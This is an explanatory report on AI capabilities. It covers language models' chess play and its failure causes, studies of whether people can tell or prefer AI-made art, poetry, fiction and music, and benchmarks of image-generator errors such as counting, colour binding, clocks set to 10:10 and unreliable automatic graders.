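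Those illegal moves are too rare to account for a gap of more than a thousand rating points. A coherence of 0.81 means that at most 19% of games contain an illegal move. If Gemini immediately lost every such game, its expected score against an equal opponent would fall from 50% to 40.5%, equivalent to 67 rating points. The effect would be larger against very weak opponents, because a player who forfeits 19% of games can never appear more than about 250 points stronger than its opponent.

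Reasoning effort may matter more. On ChessBenchLLM, Gemini 3 Pro is rated 1963 at the high setting but 623 at medium. Kolasani and colleagues also found that moving from low to high settings improved results against the random player by up to 20%. Running several copies of o4-mini and letting another copy choose among their suggestions helped much less. But more reasoning doesn't always help. GPT-5.5's ratings on ChessBenchLLM range from 378 to 523 across its four reasoning settings, and the low setting has the highest.

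### How illegal moves add up

Even a model that moves legally 97% of the time can fail during a chess game, because it has to make many moves. ChessBenchLLM allows one retry before a forfeit, and its operators say they follow FIDE's rules, which count illegal moves over the whole game.

Suppose a game lasts 40 moves, the model's first attempt at each is legal with probability p, and errors are independent. Ignoring the possibility that the retry also fails, the model survives if it makes no illegal first attempts or exactly one. The chance of a forfeit is therefore

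1 − p^40 − 40 × (1 − p) × p^39

For p = 0.97, the chance of no errors is 29.6% and the chance of exactly one is 36.6%, so the chance of two or more, which means a forfeit, is about 34%. For p = 0.995, the chance of a forfeit is 2%. The forfeit rule matters as much as the error rate, as the table shows for three possible rules.

| Legal-move rate | First illegal move loses | Second in the game loses | Three failures on one move lose |
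|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 99% | 92% | 4% |
| 97% | 70% | 34% | 0.1% |
| 99.5% | 18% | 2% | under 0.1% |

The last column is close to the rule Kolasani and colleagues used, and it depends heavily on assuming independence. A model that has misread the board may well repeat its mistake when it tries again. Illegal moves probably also cluster in complicated positions, so the table is only a rough guide to real games.

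This arithmetic helps explain why GPT-5.5 (high) is level with a random player. Its legal-move rate is 97.2%, which gives it a forfeit chance of about 31% over 40 moves. If it won every game it didn't forfeit against the random player, it would score 69% and be rated only about 140 points higher, at 540. But forfeits can't be the only reason, because Gemini 3 Flash (medium) has a similar legal-move rate of 97.9% and a rating of 1866 after 27 games.

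### Is the test format to blame?

*A Harness for LLM Chess* claims that most of the bad play comes from bad prompting, and for weaker models this claim has good support. Kolasani and colleagues had o4-mini, at its low setting, play 30 games against the random player in each of several prompt formats. It scored 73.3% in the standard format, with draws counting half. When the harness put the board and the legal moves into the prompt, so that the model only had to choose a move, it scored 96.7%. Just replacing the diagram of the board with FEN, a standard one-line notation for a chess position, raised the score to 95.0%.

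Most of the points that o4-mini lost were therefore due to the format. The simpler format raised Grok 3 Mini's score only from 61.7% to 71.7%. Removing access to the legal moves lowered Grok 3 Mini's score to 36.7% but raised o4-mini's to 86.7%. With 30 games per setting, o4-mini's increase could easily be chance.

Beating a random player takes little skill, and a better format has helped models less on harder tasks. Epoch AI's *Chess Puzzles* (2025) is a set of 100 new positions, each with one best move according to Stockfish. The model receives the position in FEN and submits a single move, so it does not have to keep track of a long game or avoid forfeiting one. In December 2025, the best score by a leading model was below 40%. Epoch also gave five human players, rated from 1700 to 2400, 20 of the puzzles each. The two best each scored 75% and the worst scored 40%, usually taking a few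 minutes per puzzle.

An outside audit found that several Claude configurations often used up their text allowance without submitting an answer. In October 2026, Epoch changed the test harness to prompt such models to continue, and to require an immediate answer if the allowance ran out. It then reran every model it could, and scores stayed broadly similar. Formatting failures had evidently hidden some of the models' ability, but not enough to change the overall results.

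### Do the models lose track of the board?

The chatbot-written summary of ChessBench instead attributes the weaker play to models not maintaining an adequate internal picture of the position. Its main evidence is that giving Claude Opus a list of legal moves raised its legal-move rate from 8% to 73%. This is weak support, because a model with the list can make a legal move by copying any entry, so failing 27% of the time suggests trouble with the instructions as well. The 8% is also strange, since every Claude Opus model on ChessBenchLLM makes legal moves at least 85% of the time without such a list.

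Liu and colleagues tested board reading more directly. They gave a model a position and a square in 200 cases, and asked which piece stood there and where it could legally move. Gemini 2.5 Pro identified every piece, and 98.5% of the moves it listed were legal. It could read a written board almost perfectly, but it solved only 14.0% of about a thousand chess puzzles, even though the harness supplied the current position at every step. Maia-1100 solved 74.6% and o3 solved 55.6%.

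They also gave models 1,000 positions from real games, with and without a list of the legal moves, and checked whether the model's move was among Stockfish's top three.

| Model | Legal, without list | Legal, with list | Top three, without list | Top three, with list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 98.0% | 99.6% | 62.0% | 58.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85.5% | 99.4% | 40.5% | 37.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 71.6% | 97.5% | 29.3% | 25.9% |
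| DeepSeek-R1 | 82.5% | 100.0% | 23.7% | 32.7% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 68.4% | 99.6% | 18.2% | 26.1% |

Giving the models a list of legal moves almost eliminated illegal moves for all five. DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet also found good moves more often, but the other three did not. This suggests that working out the legal moves was not the main obstacle for o3 and Gemini, which did not improve. For comparison, Maia-1100 chose a top-three move 78.3% of the time and a random player 14.8%.

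Losing track of the board is a bigger problem when a model has only the list of past moves. In this "blindfold" condition, without a list of legal moves, DeepSeek-R1's legal-move rate fell from 82.5% to 44.6%, while o3's fell only from 98.0% to 86.9%. Liu and colleagues read DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning and found it trying to rebuild the board move by move, which became harder as the game went on. But most harnesses give the model the current position, so this difficulty can't explain most of the bad play in them. A model's answers are also only indirect evidence of what it represents internally. Other researchers have studied these representations with probes, small classifiers that infer the board position from a network's activity.

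### Does training on chess help?

Training on chess helps general models play better. Liu and colleagues took Qwen3-8B, a small open model near the bottom of their ranking, and trained it on conversations about chess and on reasoning from games in their own arena. They then had it practice choosing moves, with Stockfish scoring each choice. Without a list of legal moves, the trained model chose a legal move 87.6% of the time, up from 9.8%. With the list, it chose one of the top three moves 40.2% of the time, up from 13.4% and slightly more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro. Without the list, it did so only 20.2% of the time, and Liu and colleagues suspect that it still relied partly on memorization.

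In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) at DeepMind took chess training much further by training transformers, the type of network behind most language models, only on chess. Their dataset, ChessBench, came from 10 million games annotated by Stockfish 16 and had 15 billion data points, or about 1,500 per game. Stockfish does the searching beforehand, and the network learns to predict its evaluations without searching. The largest network had 270 million parameters, tiny by the standards of current language models. It reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2895 in fast games against people on Lichess.

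A transformer can therefore play very strong chess without search, so the lack of a search algorithm cannot by itself explain why language models play like amateurs. But ordinary code lists the legal moves for the DeepMind network, which only has to score them, so its results don't show whether it could follow the rules unaided. The network also learned from Stockfish's evaluations of a huge number of alternative moves, while a language model's training text contains many games but mostly just the moves people played, with occasional comments.

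Andrej Karpathy has likewise credited GPT-4's improvement at chess to the amount of chess in its training data. But gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct suggests that data is not the only factor. On ChessBenchLLM it is more than 2,000 points ahead of the chat model gpt-3.5-turbo, which makes legal moves only 47.8% of the time, though the two probably saw similar text in their initial training. OpenAI designed the instruct version to continue a text rather than hold a conversation, and a chess game in written notation is a text to continue. Training for chat may have made the other model's existing chess knowledge harder to use. Liu and colleagues attribute the instruct model's skill to memorized patterns, but it can't have been replaying whole games from memory, because most games soon reach new positions.

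The evidence suggests that different models play badly for different reasons. The weakest lose largely through format errors and illegal moves, and a more helpful harness prevents many of those losses. Stronger models can read the board and mostly obey the rules, but they are bad at choosing the best legal move. Training on chess and more reasoning both improve that choice. It is hard to tell which of the two improved the recent Gemini models, because outsiders usually cannot find out how much chess a company included in its training.

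All of these ratings also depend on the models playing without outside help. A language model allowed to run programs could play better than any person by passing each position to Stockfish and repeating its answer.

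## How good is machine-made art?

Machine-made art is harder to rank than chess engines because art has no equivalent of winning a game. People who call a machine's picture or poem good may mean that nobody can tell a person didn't make it, that they prefer it to human work, that experts or buyers reward it, or that it is original. A work can do well by one of these standards and badly by another.

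### How an image generator works

Many image generators are diffusion models. To train one, a program takes a picture, stored as a long list of numbers x, and mixes it with random noise ε:

noisy picture = √a × x + √(1 − a) × ε

The number a lies between 0 and 1. At a = 0.9 the picture is still easy to recognize, and at a = 0.01 only a faint trace remains. A neural network receives the noisy picture, the noise level and the caption, and estimates the noise ε. Because the program added the noise, it can compute the network's error exactly and adjust the network to reduce it. Over millions of pictures, the network learns what pictures with a given caption usually look like.

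To make a new picture, the program starts from pure noise. The network estimates the noise, the program removes a little of it, and this repeats on the slightly clearer result, often for 20 to 50 steps. Removing all the estimated noise at the start would give a blur, because the network's first estimate amounts to roughly an average of all the pictures that fit the description. Early steps determine the overall layout, and later steps add the details.

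The description steers every step. The network makes one estimate with the description (c) and one without it (u), and the program exaggerates the difference:

estimate used = u + w × (c − u)

If u is 0.40, c is 0.50 and w is 7 for some number in the picture, the program uses 1.10. A higher w makes the picture fit the description more closely but the results less varied.

Stable Diffusion XL, an open model from 2023, does all this in a compressed version of the picture, and a separate network turns the result into pixels. According to *Visually grounded emotion regulation via diffusion models and user-driven reappraisal*, a paper on a psychological use of the model, an encoder turns the text description into a sequence of numerical codes. The denoising network uses these codes at several scales, from the whole composition down to small areas.

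Newer image generators use a language model for part of the work. With DALL-E 3, released in 2023, ChatGPT expanded a short request into a detailed description before passing it to the image generator. In 2025 OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o that produces the image itself, piece by piece, predicting each piece from the request and the earlier pieces, much as it predicts the next word of a text. In other systems, a language model plans the picture and a diffusion model renders it. These designs follow complicated instructions better than older ones, but they still make errors in counting and layout. Companies publish little about their current products, so outsiders often don't know which design a product uses.

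### Can people tell?

In 2024 Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, asked his readers to classify 50 pictures as made by a person or by AI. People had made 24 of them and AI systems 26. About 11,000 readers took part, and their median score was 60%, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

In Astral Codex Ten's *How Did You Do On The AI Art Turing Test?*, Alexander explains how he chose the works. He took most of the AI pictures from hobbyists, discarded any with garbled text or misshapen hands, and avoided DALL-E's familiar house style. He also tried to leave out human works that would be easy to identify, such as those with legible writing. He acknowledges that people would probably do better on a random sample of AI pictures.

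Many of the mistakes came from assumptions about style. Alexander estimated that readers would call 75% of the pictures human in an evenly mixed set of nineteenth-century pictures, but only 31% in an evenly mixed digital set. They took all the AI-generated Impressionist pictures for human work, and the only human one, a Gauguin, for AI. Sixty percent thought that *The Apotheosis of Homer*, painted by Ingres in 1827, was AI-generated, perhaps because its Greek lettering looks like garbled English.

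Some people were much better at this. Professional artists averaged 66%, and those who also hated AI art averaged 68%. Five people got 49 of the 50 right. Even if everyone had a 70% chance on each picture, the expected number of scores that high among 11,000 people would be about 0.004, so luck can't explain them. Recognizing some of the human works may have helped.

In a 2024 study, Brian Porter and Edouard Machery had ChatGPT-3.5, already an old model, imitate ten well-known poets. They used the first five poems it wrote for each poet, whereas a person had picked out the best AI pictures. According to Smithsonian magazine's *ChatGPT or Shakespeare?*, 1,634 people each read five poems by one poet and five imitations, and classified about 46% of the poems correctly, slightly worse than guessing.

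The computer scientist Ernest Davis objects that the poems are easy to tell apart. *ChatGPT's Poetry is Incompetent and Banal* (Davis, 2024) proposes a rule that attributes a poem to ChatGPT if it is a Shakespearean sonnet, a single couplet, or a series of four-line stanzas rhymed AABB or ABAB. The rule is right for about 88% of the poems in the study. Davis devised it after reading them, but it also correctly classifies 85% of the 702 poems in an anthology of human verse. He thinks readers would score very high after seeing five labeled examples of each kind, though he didn't test this. So the participants probably failed because they had the wrong idea of what AI poetry looks like. Copying may also have misled a few of them, since one of ChatGPT's fifty "imitations" was the opening of *The Canterbury Tales*.

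*Echoes of Humanity* (Figueiredo, Martinelli and colleagues, 2025) tested whether listeners could tell AI-made songs from human ones. The AI songs came from Reddit, where people had posted what they made with the commercial generator Suno, so the users had already done some of the selecting. Each of 308 listeners heard four pairs, each with one Suno song and one by an independent artist. They could say which song was AI-made, or answer that both were, that neither was, or that they couldn't tell, and 43% of answers were one of the last three. When listeners chose one song, they were right 53% of the time for random pairs, no better than guessing, but 66% of the time for pairs that sounded alike. Similar songs may make it easier to notice what differs, such as an artificial voice. People who had played an instrument for over ten years did better, as did those who already knew about AI music.

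### Do people like it better?

Alexander also asked readers for their favorite picture, and their answers show only a very small preference for AI art. *Beauty Is Human* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) found that 55.6% of favorites were AI-made, while AI pictures made up 52% of the set. Alexander had concluded that most people slightly preferred AI art, since the two most popular pictures were AI-made, as were six of the top ten. Readers who loathed AI art leaned slightly toward the human pictures, with only 47% choosing an AI-made favorite. Alexander had written that this group still preferred AI art, because its two most common favorites were AI-made.

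Porter and Machery had another 696 people rate ten poems, half of them by ChatGPT, on 14 qualities. The third who were told nothing about authorship rated the AI poems higher than the human ones. Ten poems are a small sample, and most participants in the research seldom read poetry. Porter and Machery suggest that readers liked the AI poems because they were easier to understand. People most often mistook T. S. Eliot's "The Boston Evening Transcript" for AI work, and one person who did so complained that it made no sense. Davis accepts Porter and Machery's explanation, although he considers the human poems far better. He suspects that more accessible poets, such as Kipling or Frost, would have done better against ChatGPT.

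If so, experienced readers should be harder to please. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) describes a test of fiction and literary nonfiction. Three chatbots and graduates of creative-writing programs wrote passages of up to 450 words in the style of 50 acclaimed authors. 28 writing graduates and 516 general readers compared human and AI passages without knowing which was which. The researchers also fine-tuned ChatGPT (trained it further) on the complete works of each of 30 of the authors.

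| Chose the AI passage | Experts, for style | Experts, for quality | General readers, for style | General readers, for quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbots with instructions and examples | 29% | 27% | 51% | 57% |
| ChatGPT fine-tuned on the author | 74% | 58% | 80% | 70% |

(The paper gives the second row directly; the first is a conversion of its odds ratios on the same basis.)

In *Artt in the Age of Artifficial Intelligence*, Lantz discusses the objection that people like AI pictures because the pictures are kitsch and people like kitsch. The first row fits this objection. The writing graduates rejected the ordinary chatbots' prose but preferred the fine-tuned model's, so their training doesn't simply make them dislike whatever a machine writes. Fine-tuning removed many of the clichés, and a leading AI detector caught only 3% of the new passages, compared with 97% of the earlier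 ones.

This is the best evidence here that AI writing can satisfy experts, but the task was narrow. The human writers had to imitate someone else's style, and no one had to sustain a plot over the length of a novel. The chatbots are from 2024, so the results for the unmodified ones may be out of date.

### What a label does

People judge a work differently depending on who they believe made it. In Porter and Machery's experiment, participants who were told that poems were by AI rated them lower than those who believed they were reading human work, regardless of who had actually written them. The "human" label also named a famous poet, so reputation may explain some of the difference. But Chen and colleagues cite similar results for paintings, where people found the same picture less beautiful, profound and valuable when it was labelled as AI-made. In one experiment, this happened even though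 participants said they couldn't tell AI and human work apart.

When art is unlabeled, people are more likely to think a person made the works they like. In Alexander's test, 76.6% of readers believed that a person had made their favorite picture, while 54.6% of other readers believed this of the same pictures. The gap was about as large for AI-made favorites as for human-made ones. Perhaps people enjoy a picture more if they think a person made it, or perhaps they assume a person made it because they enjoy it. The poetry data give some support to the second explanation. Participants rated each poem before guessing its author, and each extra point on a seven-point quality scale raised the chance of a "human" guess by 11.5 percentage points. However, they may already have suspected who or what wrote the poem while rating it.

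Of the readers who loathed AI art but picked an AI-made picture as their favorite, 80% thought a person had made it. Such mistakes could help keep opinions of AI art low.

People may have reasons other than prejudice for liking a picture less when it is labelled as AI-made. They may reasonably care about the effort behind a work or what its maker lived through, just as a reader may lose interest in a memoir on learning that it was made up. But a critic who says that AI pictures simply look bad should be able to identify them without the label.

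### The Colorado prize

In August 2022 Jason Allen won first prize for digital art by emerging artists at the Colorado State Fair with *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial*, a scene of robed figures in an ornate hall. He had made it with the image generator Midjourney, which he named in his entry. The judges said afterward that they hadn't realized Midjourney was an AI system, but would have given him the prize anyway.

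Midjourney produced the figures, the light and most of the composition. Allen told the US Copyright Office that he wrote and revised his prompts at least 624 times. He then chose among the results, repaired flaws in Photoshop and enlarged the picture with another program. Because the starting noise is random, the same prompt gives a different picture each time, so repeated attempts alone greatly improve the chance of getting a good one. If one output in 200 were good enough to win, the probability of getting at least one winner in 624 independent attempts would be 1 − 0.995^624, or about 96%.

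The prize therefore shows what a determined person could get out of Midjourney, but is little guide to its typical output. The skill Allen needed is harder to judge. He had to recognize a winning picture among hundreds, and his revisions presumably improved the odds. *Unlimited Editions* (2025) raises the question of whether people can prompt well by intuition or have to learn it. The Colorado result can't settle this, because nobody else worked with the same tools for the same amount of time. In 2023 the Copyright Office refused to register the picture unless Allen gave up any claim to the parts Midjourney had generated. It reasoned that his prompts influenced the image without determining it, while Allen argued that prompting was itself creative work.

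Popularity and price are even less direct tests of quality than judges' opinions. Figueiredo and colleagues note that music projects that release only AI songs, such as The Velvet Sundown, have reached millions of streams, but publicity and recommendation software also affect stream counts. A perfect copy of a painting sells for far less than the original, so prices depend on more than how a work looks.

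### Is it original?

A story can seem fresh to a reader even if many others resemble it. In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) asked 293 people to write eight-sentence stories. Some could request one opening idea from GPT-4, some up to five, and the rest none. Another 600 people, who didn't know about the AI ideas, then rated six stories each. They rated stories from the one-idea group 5.4% higher for novelty than unaided stories, and stories from the five-idea group 8.1% higher. Writers who scored lowest on a separate word test of creativity gained the most, while those who scored highest gained almost nothing.

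The stories in the AI groups were also more alike in meaning, as measured by software. The increase in similarity was modest, about a tenth of the range among unaided stories. A rater who reads six stories can hardly notice such a pattern, which explains how novelty ratings and similarity could rise together. *Designing human and generative AI collaboration* found that as people left more of the creative work to AI, their stories drew less on personal experience and more on popular genres such as fantasy and crime, which may be where the similarity comes from.

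With no person involved, the narrowing can be much stronger. In *Autonomous language-image generation loops converge to generic visual motifs* (2025), Hintze, Proschinger Åström and Schossau had Stable Diffusion XL make a picture, a second model describe it, and the generator make a new picture from that description, repeating the cycle a hundred times. One run began with a prime minister studying papers on a peace deal, moved to people reading in a library, and ended with a luxurious red room. The researchers sorted the final images from 700 runs into 12 groups, including stormy lighthouses, gothic cathedrals and palatial interiors, and called the result "visual elevator music".

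The number 12 deserves some caution because the clustering method behind it always produces groups, and some of the groups are broad, such as landscapes and animals. The models were also fairly old open ones. Some drift is expected, since a short description leaves out most of a picture and the generator fills the gaps with whatever is most typical. People who pass stories or drawings along a chain also drift toward the familiar, and Hintze and colleagues didn't run the same task with people. Their experiment is good evidence about machines running on their own, but weaker evidence about an artist who rejects most of what the machine produces.

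### Mastery or imitation?

Alexander concluded that AI systems seem to be good at art, since many people who call AI art hideous can't tell it from the work of great artists. The fine-tuned fiction is stronger evidence, because experts preferred it to the work of trained writers. The fact that AI imitates is not a decisive objection, since human artists have always learned by copying.

Skeptics reply that fooling people is too low a standard. Sumner, in *School of Rembrandt, fake Vermeers, and AI art*, recalls that Han van Meegeren's forged Vermeers deceived the experts of his day but look plainly inferior now. Viewers may likewise get better at seeing what is wrong with AI pictures. An artist friend of Alexander's already could. She disliked *Ancient Gate*, an AI picture he admired, because its ornaments didn't look like anything, even worn-down versions of something, and one column had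 a doorway for no reason while the other had none. *Survey on the Evaluation of Generative Models in Music* (2025) similarly criticizes tests like these for rewarding imitation over originality, since they count being indistinguishable from human work as creative success.

Part of the disagreement is about the word "creative". The philosopher Margaret Boden distinguished three kinds of creativity: combining familiar ideas in new ways, exploring what an existing style allows, and changing a style's rules to make new kinds of work possible. Image generators clearly do the first two. Alexander offers one possible example of the third, an AI picture of a bird in a style he had never seen a human use, but one odd picture that nobody has built on is weak evidence.

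Blind preference tests would be a poor way to find a better case. When the Impressionists first exhibited together in 1874, many critics thought their paintings looked unfinished, and a vote that year might well have favored conventional academic work. The AI pictures that did so well with Alexander's readers were mostly in the Impressionist style, which the public has had 150 years to learn to like.

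## What do image generators still get wrong?

Image generators can produce attractive pictures that don't match the description. Early ones often drew malformed hands and garbled letters, miscounted objects, or gave one object's color to another. According to *Visual Generation in the New Era* (2026), the 2022 set of test prompts DrawBench already covered counting, spatial relations and the matching of properties to objects. *Benchmarking Frontier Text-to-Image Models on Image-Description Prompts* (2026) lists legible text among the concerns of such early test sets. Some of these errors are now rare, at least when the request is short, but others remain common.

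### Hands and lettering

Hands with too many fingers were probably the best-known flaw of the image generators of 2022 and 2023. Fingers are small, overlap and bend in many ways, and a hand with six of them still looks much like a hand. Vargas (2026), in *AI image generators have escaped nightmare fingers*, tested three current generators and found fewer obvious failures, though subtler flaws remained. Rebules (2026), in *Best AI Image Models 2026*, also reports that broken anatomy is becoming less common in the top models, based on tests by thirteen professionals for Everypixel, which itself offers image generation. Neither gives an error rate, so it's hard to say how much the problem has shrunk.

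Lettering has improved too. International Business Times' *ChatGPT vs Gemini vs Grok vs Claude* (2026) reports major gains in readable text, enough to make ChatGPT well suited to posters and product mockups. Image generators still struggle with longer or more constrained text. *GenOlympiad* (Hu, Bell and Zheng, 2026) tested more than 20 models on 801 deliberately difficult prompts, such as a page with twelve rhyming lines that all end in "-ation". Google's Nano Banana Pro did best among the dedicated image generators, getting 41.5% of the text prompts fully correct. OpenAI's GPT-Image-1, from 2025, got 11.4%.

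### Counts, positions and colors

*GenEval* (Ghosh, Hajishirzi and Schmidt, 2023) became a standard benchmark for simple requests. It has 553 short prompts in six categories, and each model made four pictures per prompt. An object detector, which is a type of neural network, found and outlined the objects in each picture, and ordinary code checked their number and arrangement. Another network, CLIP, identified the colors. The table gives the share of correct pictures for two of the best models of the time.

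| Category | Stable Diffusion XL | IF-XL |
|---|---|---|
| One object | 98% | 97% |
| Two different objects | 74% | 74% |
| Two to four of the same object | 39% | 66% |
| One object in a given color | 85% | 81% |
| Two objects in given positions | 15% | 13% |
| Two objects, each in its own color | 23% | 35% |

The mistakes followed patterns. IF-XL tended to put the first object mentioned in the prompt on the left, and the older Stable Diffusion 2.1 often swapped the two colors.

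Newer models get nearly all of these short prompts right. In *GenEval 2* (Kamath, Chang and colleagues, 2025), human judges accepted 96.7% of the pictures made by Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, also known as Nano Banana, when a language model had first expanded the prompts. Even if every failure had involved position, the model would have got about 80% of the position prompts right.

Image generators still often miscount when a prompt asks for larger numbers of objects. Nano Banana Pro fully satisfied only 17.1% of GenOlympiad's prompts on quantity and precision, which require, for example, 35 objects or an exact angle. Generators also often misplace objects relative to one another in more complicated scenes. On GenEval 2, which adds relations such as "behind", Alibaba's Qwen-Image drew the right objects 99% of the time but placed them correctly only 60% of the time.

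Image generators give properties to the wrong objects less often than they used to, but some kinds of this error persist. *SANEval* (2026) tested six generators on increasingly complex prompts and found that they were best at matching colors to the right objects and that their handling of shapes worsened fastest. *CCG Diffusion* (October 2026) still treats merged objects, and properties that spread from one object to another, as problems to fix.

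### Why properties end up on the wrong object

Part of the explanation is how developers trained CLIP, whose text encoder many generators have used to turn the prompt into numbers. CLIP learned to match each picture in a large batch with its caption. Suppose one picture shows a red car next to a blue bicycle, and the other captions describe beaches, dinners and dogs. CLIP can then find the right caption just by detecting the words "red", "blue", "car" and "bicycle". Word order would matter only if the batch also contained a caption like "a blue car next to a red bicycle", which hardly ever happens.

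*When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words* (Yuksekgonul et al., 2022) found that CLIP and similar models often fail to distinguish a correct caption from a rearranged one. These models treat a caption much like a "bag of words", or unordered set. *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (2025) locates the problem in how CLIP compares text with pictures, not in how it encodes either one. If that is right, image generators may be failing to use information in the encoded prompt about which color belongs to which object.

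GenEval's results also suggest that the text encoder is only part of the cause. The three IF models share one text encoder, a language model called T5, but differ in the size of the networks that make the picture. The smallest model put both colors on the right objects in 14% of pictures, the middle one in 17% and the largest in 35%. A better picture network can therefore reduce swaps without any change to the encoder. At each step, that network has to use "blue" in the area becoming the bicycle and "red" in the area becoming the car, and it can mix them up even if the encoding is perfect. Accuracy on position didn't improve steadily with size (10%, 15% and 13%), so improving it may require different training data or a better encoder.

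### "No elephant"

Users of early image generators found that asking for a room with no elephant could produce one with an elephant. Captions mostly describe what a picture shows, so in training the word "elephant" was nearly always paired with a picture of one. The "no" will also have little effect if the text encoder largely ignores how words combine.

Some generators avoid this with a separate box where users list what they don't want in the picture. In the guidance formula from the previous section, the program can then use an estimate for "elephant" in place of the one made without a description, which pushes the picture away from elephants. A language model that rewrites the request can also leave the word out. But none of GenEval, GenEval 2 and GenOlympiad has a category for negation, so it is unclear how often the products of 2026 still make this mistake.

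### Clocks at ten past ten

Watch sellers usually set the hands to 10:10 because buyers find it attractive, as Popular Science's *Why does AI suck at making clocks?* explains. Cazzaniga (2026), in *It's Always 10:10*, measured how often image generators reproduce this setting. In October 2026 he prompted 52 models for pictures of three identical clocks without specifying a time, and in 67% of the pictures all three clocks showed 10:10. He then asked 20 current models to set the clocks to 2:35, 6:50 and 11:20.

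| How the request gave the times | All three clocks correct | All three at 10:10 |
|---|---|---|
| In digits | 34% | 21% |
| Position of each hand described in words | 30% | 18% |
| In words, with a drawn diagram attached | 75% | 2% |

(Two models could not accept a diagram. Without them, the score for digits is 38%.)

A few models can reliably draw a clock at a given time, but the rest commonly fail. Two versions of OpenAI's GPT-Image-2.5 got every picture right from digits alone. Nano Banana Pro, the best dedicated generator on GenOlympiad, got none of nine right on one platform and three of eighteen on another. Microsoft's MAI Image 2.5 set every clock to 10:10 whether the request used digits or words, but got all nine pictures right with the diagram. It could evidently draw the hands in other positions, but didn't do so from a written request.

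In a pilot test, an older model, Seedream 4, printed the requested times in small date windows on the dials but left the hands at 10:10. This fits Cazzaniga's suggestion that models have a strong habit from training and only a weak link between a described position and the geometry they draw. His experiment doesn't test where the habit comes from, though advertising photographs are the obvious candidate. The diagram also made some of the clocks plainer, which may have made them easier to draw or to read.

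AI models, which are not very good at reading clocks, read the dials in these pictures. Two of them, working separately and without knowing the requested time, agreed on 96% of the dials. No person has checked a sample of those dials, so the two models may have made some of the same errors. But *Continuous Angular Control in Text-to-Image Generation via Geometric Token Encoding* (2026) found a similar pattern using human annotators. Although the requested times varied, 48% of the readable clocks by Flux.2 and 47% of those by Nano Banana showed 10:10.

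Image generators have also had trouble drawing a wine glass filled to the brim, since photographs usually show glasses partly full. Cazzaniga mentions this as another well-known example but didn't test it. The problem was familiar by July 2025, when a blog post described training Stable Diffusion further just to draw full glasses. The benchmarks here don't score it separately, so it is unclear whether the best current models have solved it.

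### When the grader is wrong

Most of these scores come from automatic graders, which make mistakes. In 2023, GenEval's grader agreed with human annotators on 83% of pictures, nearly as often as the annotators agreed with one another (88%). Kamath and colleagues repeated the comparison with eight models and more than 23,000 human judgments. For Stable Diffusion 2.1, from 2022, the grader's score was 44.8% and the human score was 42.5%. For Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, without expanded prompts, the grader's score was 75.4% and the human score was 93.1%.

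GenEval's grader stayed the same while image generators changed. Its detector was trained on an older collection of photographs, and its rules reject some correct pictures. For example, a picture of a suitcase under a table can fail because the outlines of the two objects overlap too much. GenEval therefore still looked unsolved after the best models had nearly solved it. Papers in the field often claim progress based on gains of two or three points, far less than the grader's error.

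*EPIC* (2026) reports another sign of the same problem. GPT-5.5 rechecked 227 pictures that GenEval's grader had failed and judged 190 of them correct. This is weaker evidence than human judgments because GPT-5.5 is also an automatic grader. It rechecked only the failures, so the audit can't show how many bad pictures had passed.

A lenient grader makes a benchmark look closer to solved than it is. On whole prompts, Gemini 2.5 Flash Image gets 44.6% by GenEval 2's recommended automatic score, but human raters accepted only 31.0%. SANEval's grader correlates only weakly with human ratings (0.22), though GenEval's did worse in the same comparison (−0.03).

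In GenOlympiad, Hu and colleagues tried to make grading more reliable by breaking it into simple steps. To check for 35 objects, a vision model draws a box around each one and checks the boxes, and ordinary code then counts them. On 117 questions that required this kind of evidence, the vision model agreed with people 68.4% of the time when asked directly and 91.5% of the time with the boxes and lines. If the vision model can't locate the objects, GenOlympiad drops the prompt from the image generator's score. This happens more often with weaker generators and probably inflates their scores, because errors in the objects can be what makes a picture hard to grade.

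### Five requirements at once

GenEval 2 has 800 prompts with three to ten requirements each. "Three pink pigs jumping over a sheep", for example, has five: the pigs, the number, the color, the jumping and the sheep. In the human evaluation, Qwen-Image had the highest scores, satisfying 85.3% of individual requirements but only 35.8% of whole prompts.

Most of the gap between accuracy on single requirements and accuracy on whole prompts arises because the probabilities of meeting each requirement multiply. A model that meets each of five independent requirements 90% of the time meets all five in 0.9^5, or about 59%, of pictures. To get all five right in 90% of pictures, it would need to meet each one about 98% of the time. Qwen-Image meets 85.3% of individual requirements. The same calculation, averaged over prompts with three to ten requirements, gives an expected whole-prompt accuracy of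 about 38%, close to the actual 35.8%.

The fit is worse for the longest prompts. For prompts with ten requirements, multiplication predicts an average success rate of about one in ten for the four best models, but the actual rate was close to zero. This may be because longer prompts include more of the hard requirements, such as counts and relations, or because the requirements interfere with one another.

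Image generators can also meet or miss several requirements together. In Cazzaniga's test with digits, 43% of individual clocks were correct. All three clocks were correct in 34% of pictures, compared with the 8% expected if errors were independent, because a few models got almost every clock right and many got almost none.

### Pictures that look expert

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has long used labeled bicycles to test image generators. His article *ChatGPT's "powerful new image engine"* describes a diagram made by the version of ChatGPT's image generator released in April 2026. The diagram labels the rear brake as the seat stay (part of the frame) and the large rear gear as the brake, and its label for a spoke points at empty space. The professional finish hides these errors from viewers who don't know bicycles. Marcus concludes that the system does not understand how the parts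 work, though he grants that the average person couldn't draw such a diagram either.

GenOlympiad scores a picture's appearance separately from how well it matches the prompt. The first column of figures is the share of prompts for which a picture met every hard requirement, and the second is GPT-4.1's rating of its appearance.

| System | All requirements met | Appearance, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
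| GPT-6 Astra, writing code | 40.5% | 4.61 |
| Nano Banana Pro | 23.9% | 5.08 |
| Seedream 5.0 Pro | 15.1% | 4.62 |
| GPT-Image-2.5 | 14.9% | 5.51 |
| Nano Banana | 5.5% | 2.99 |

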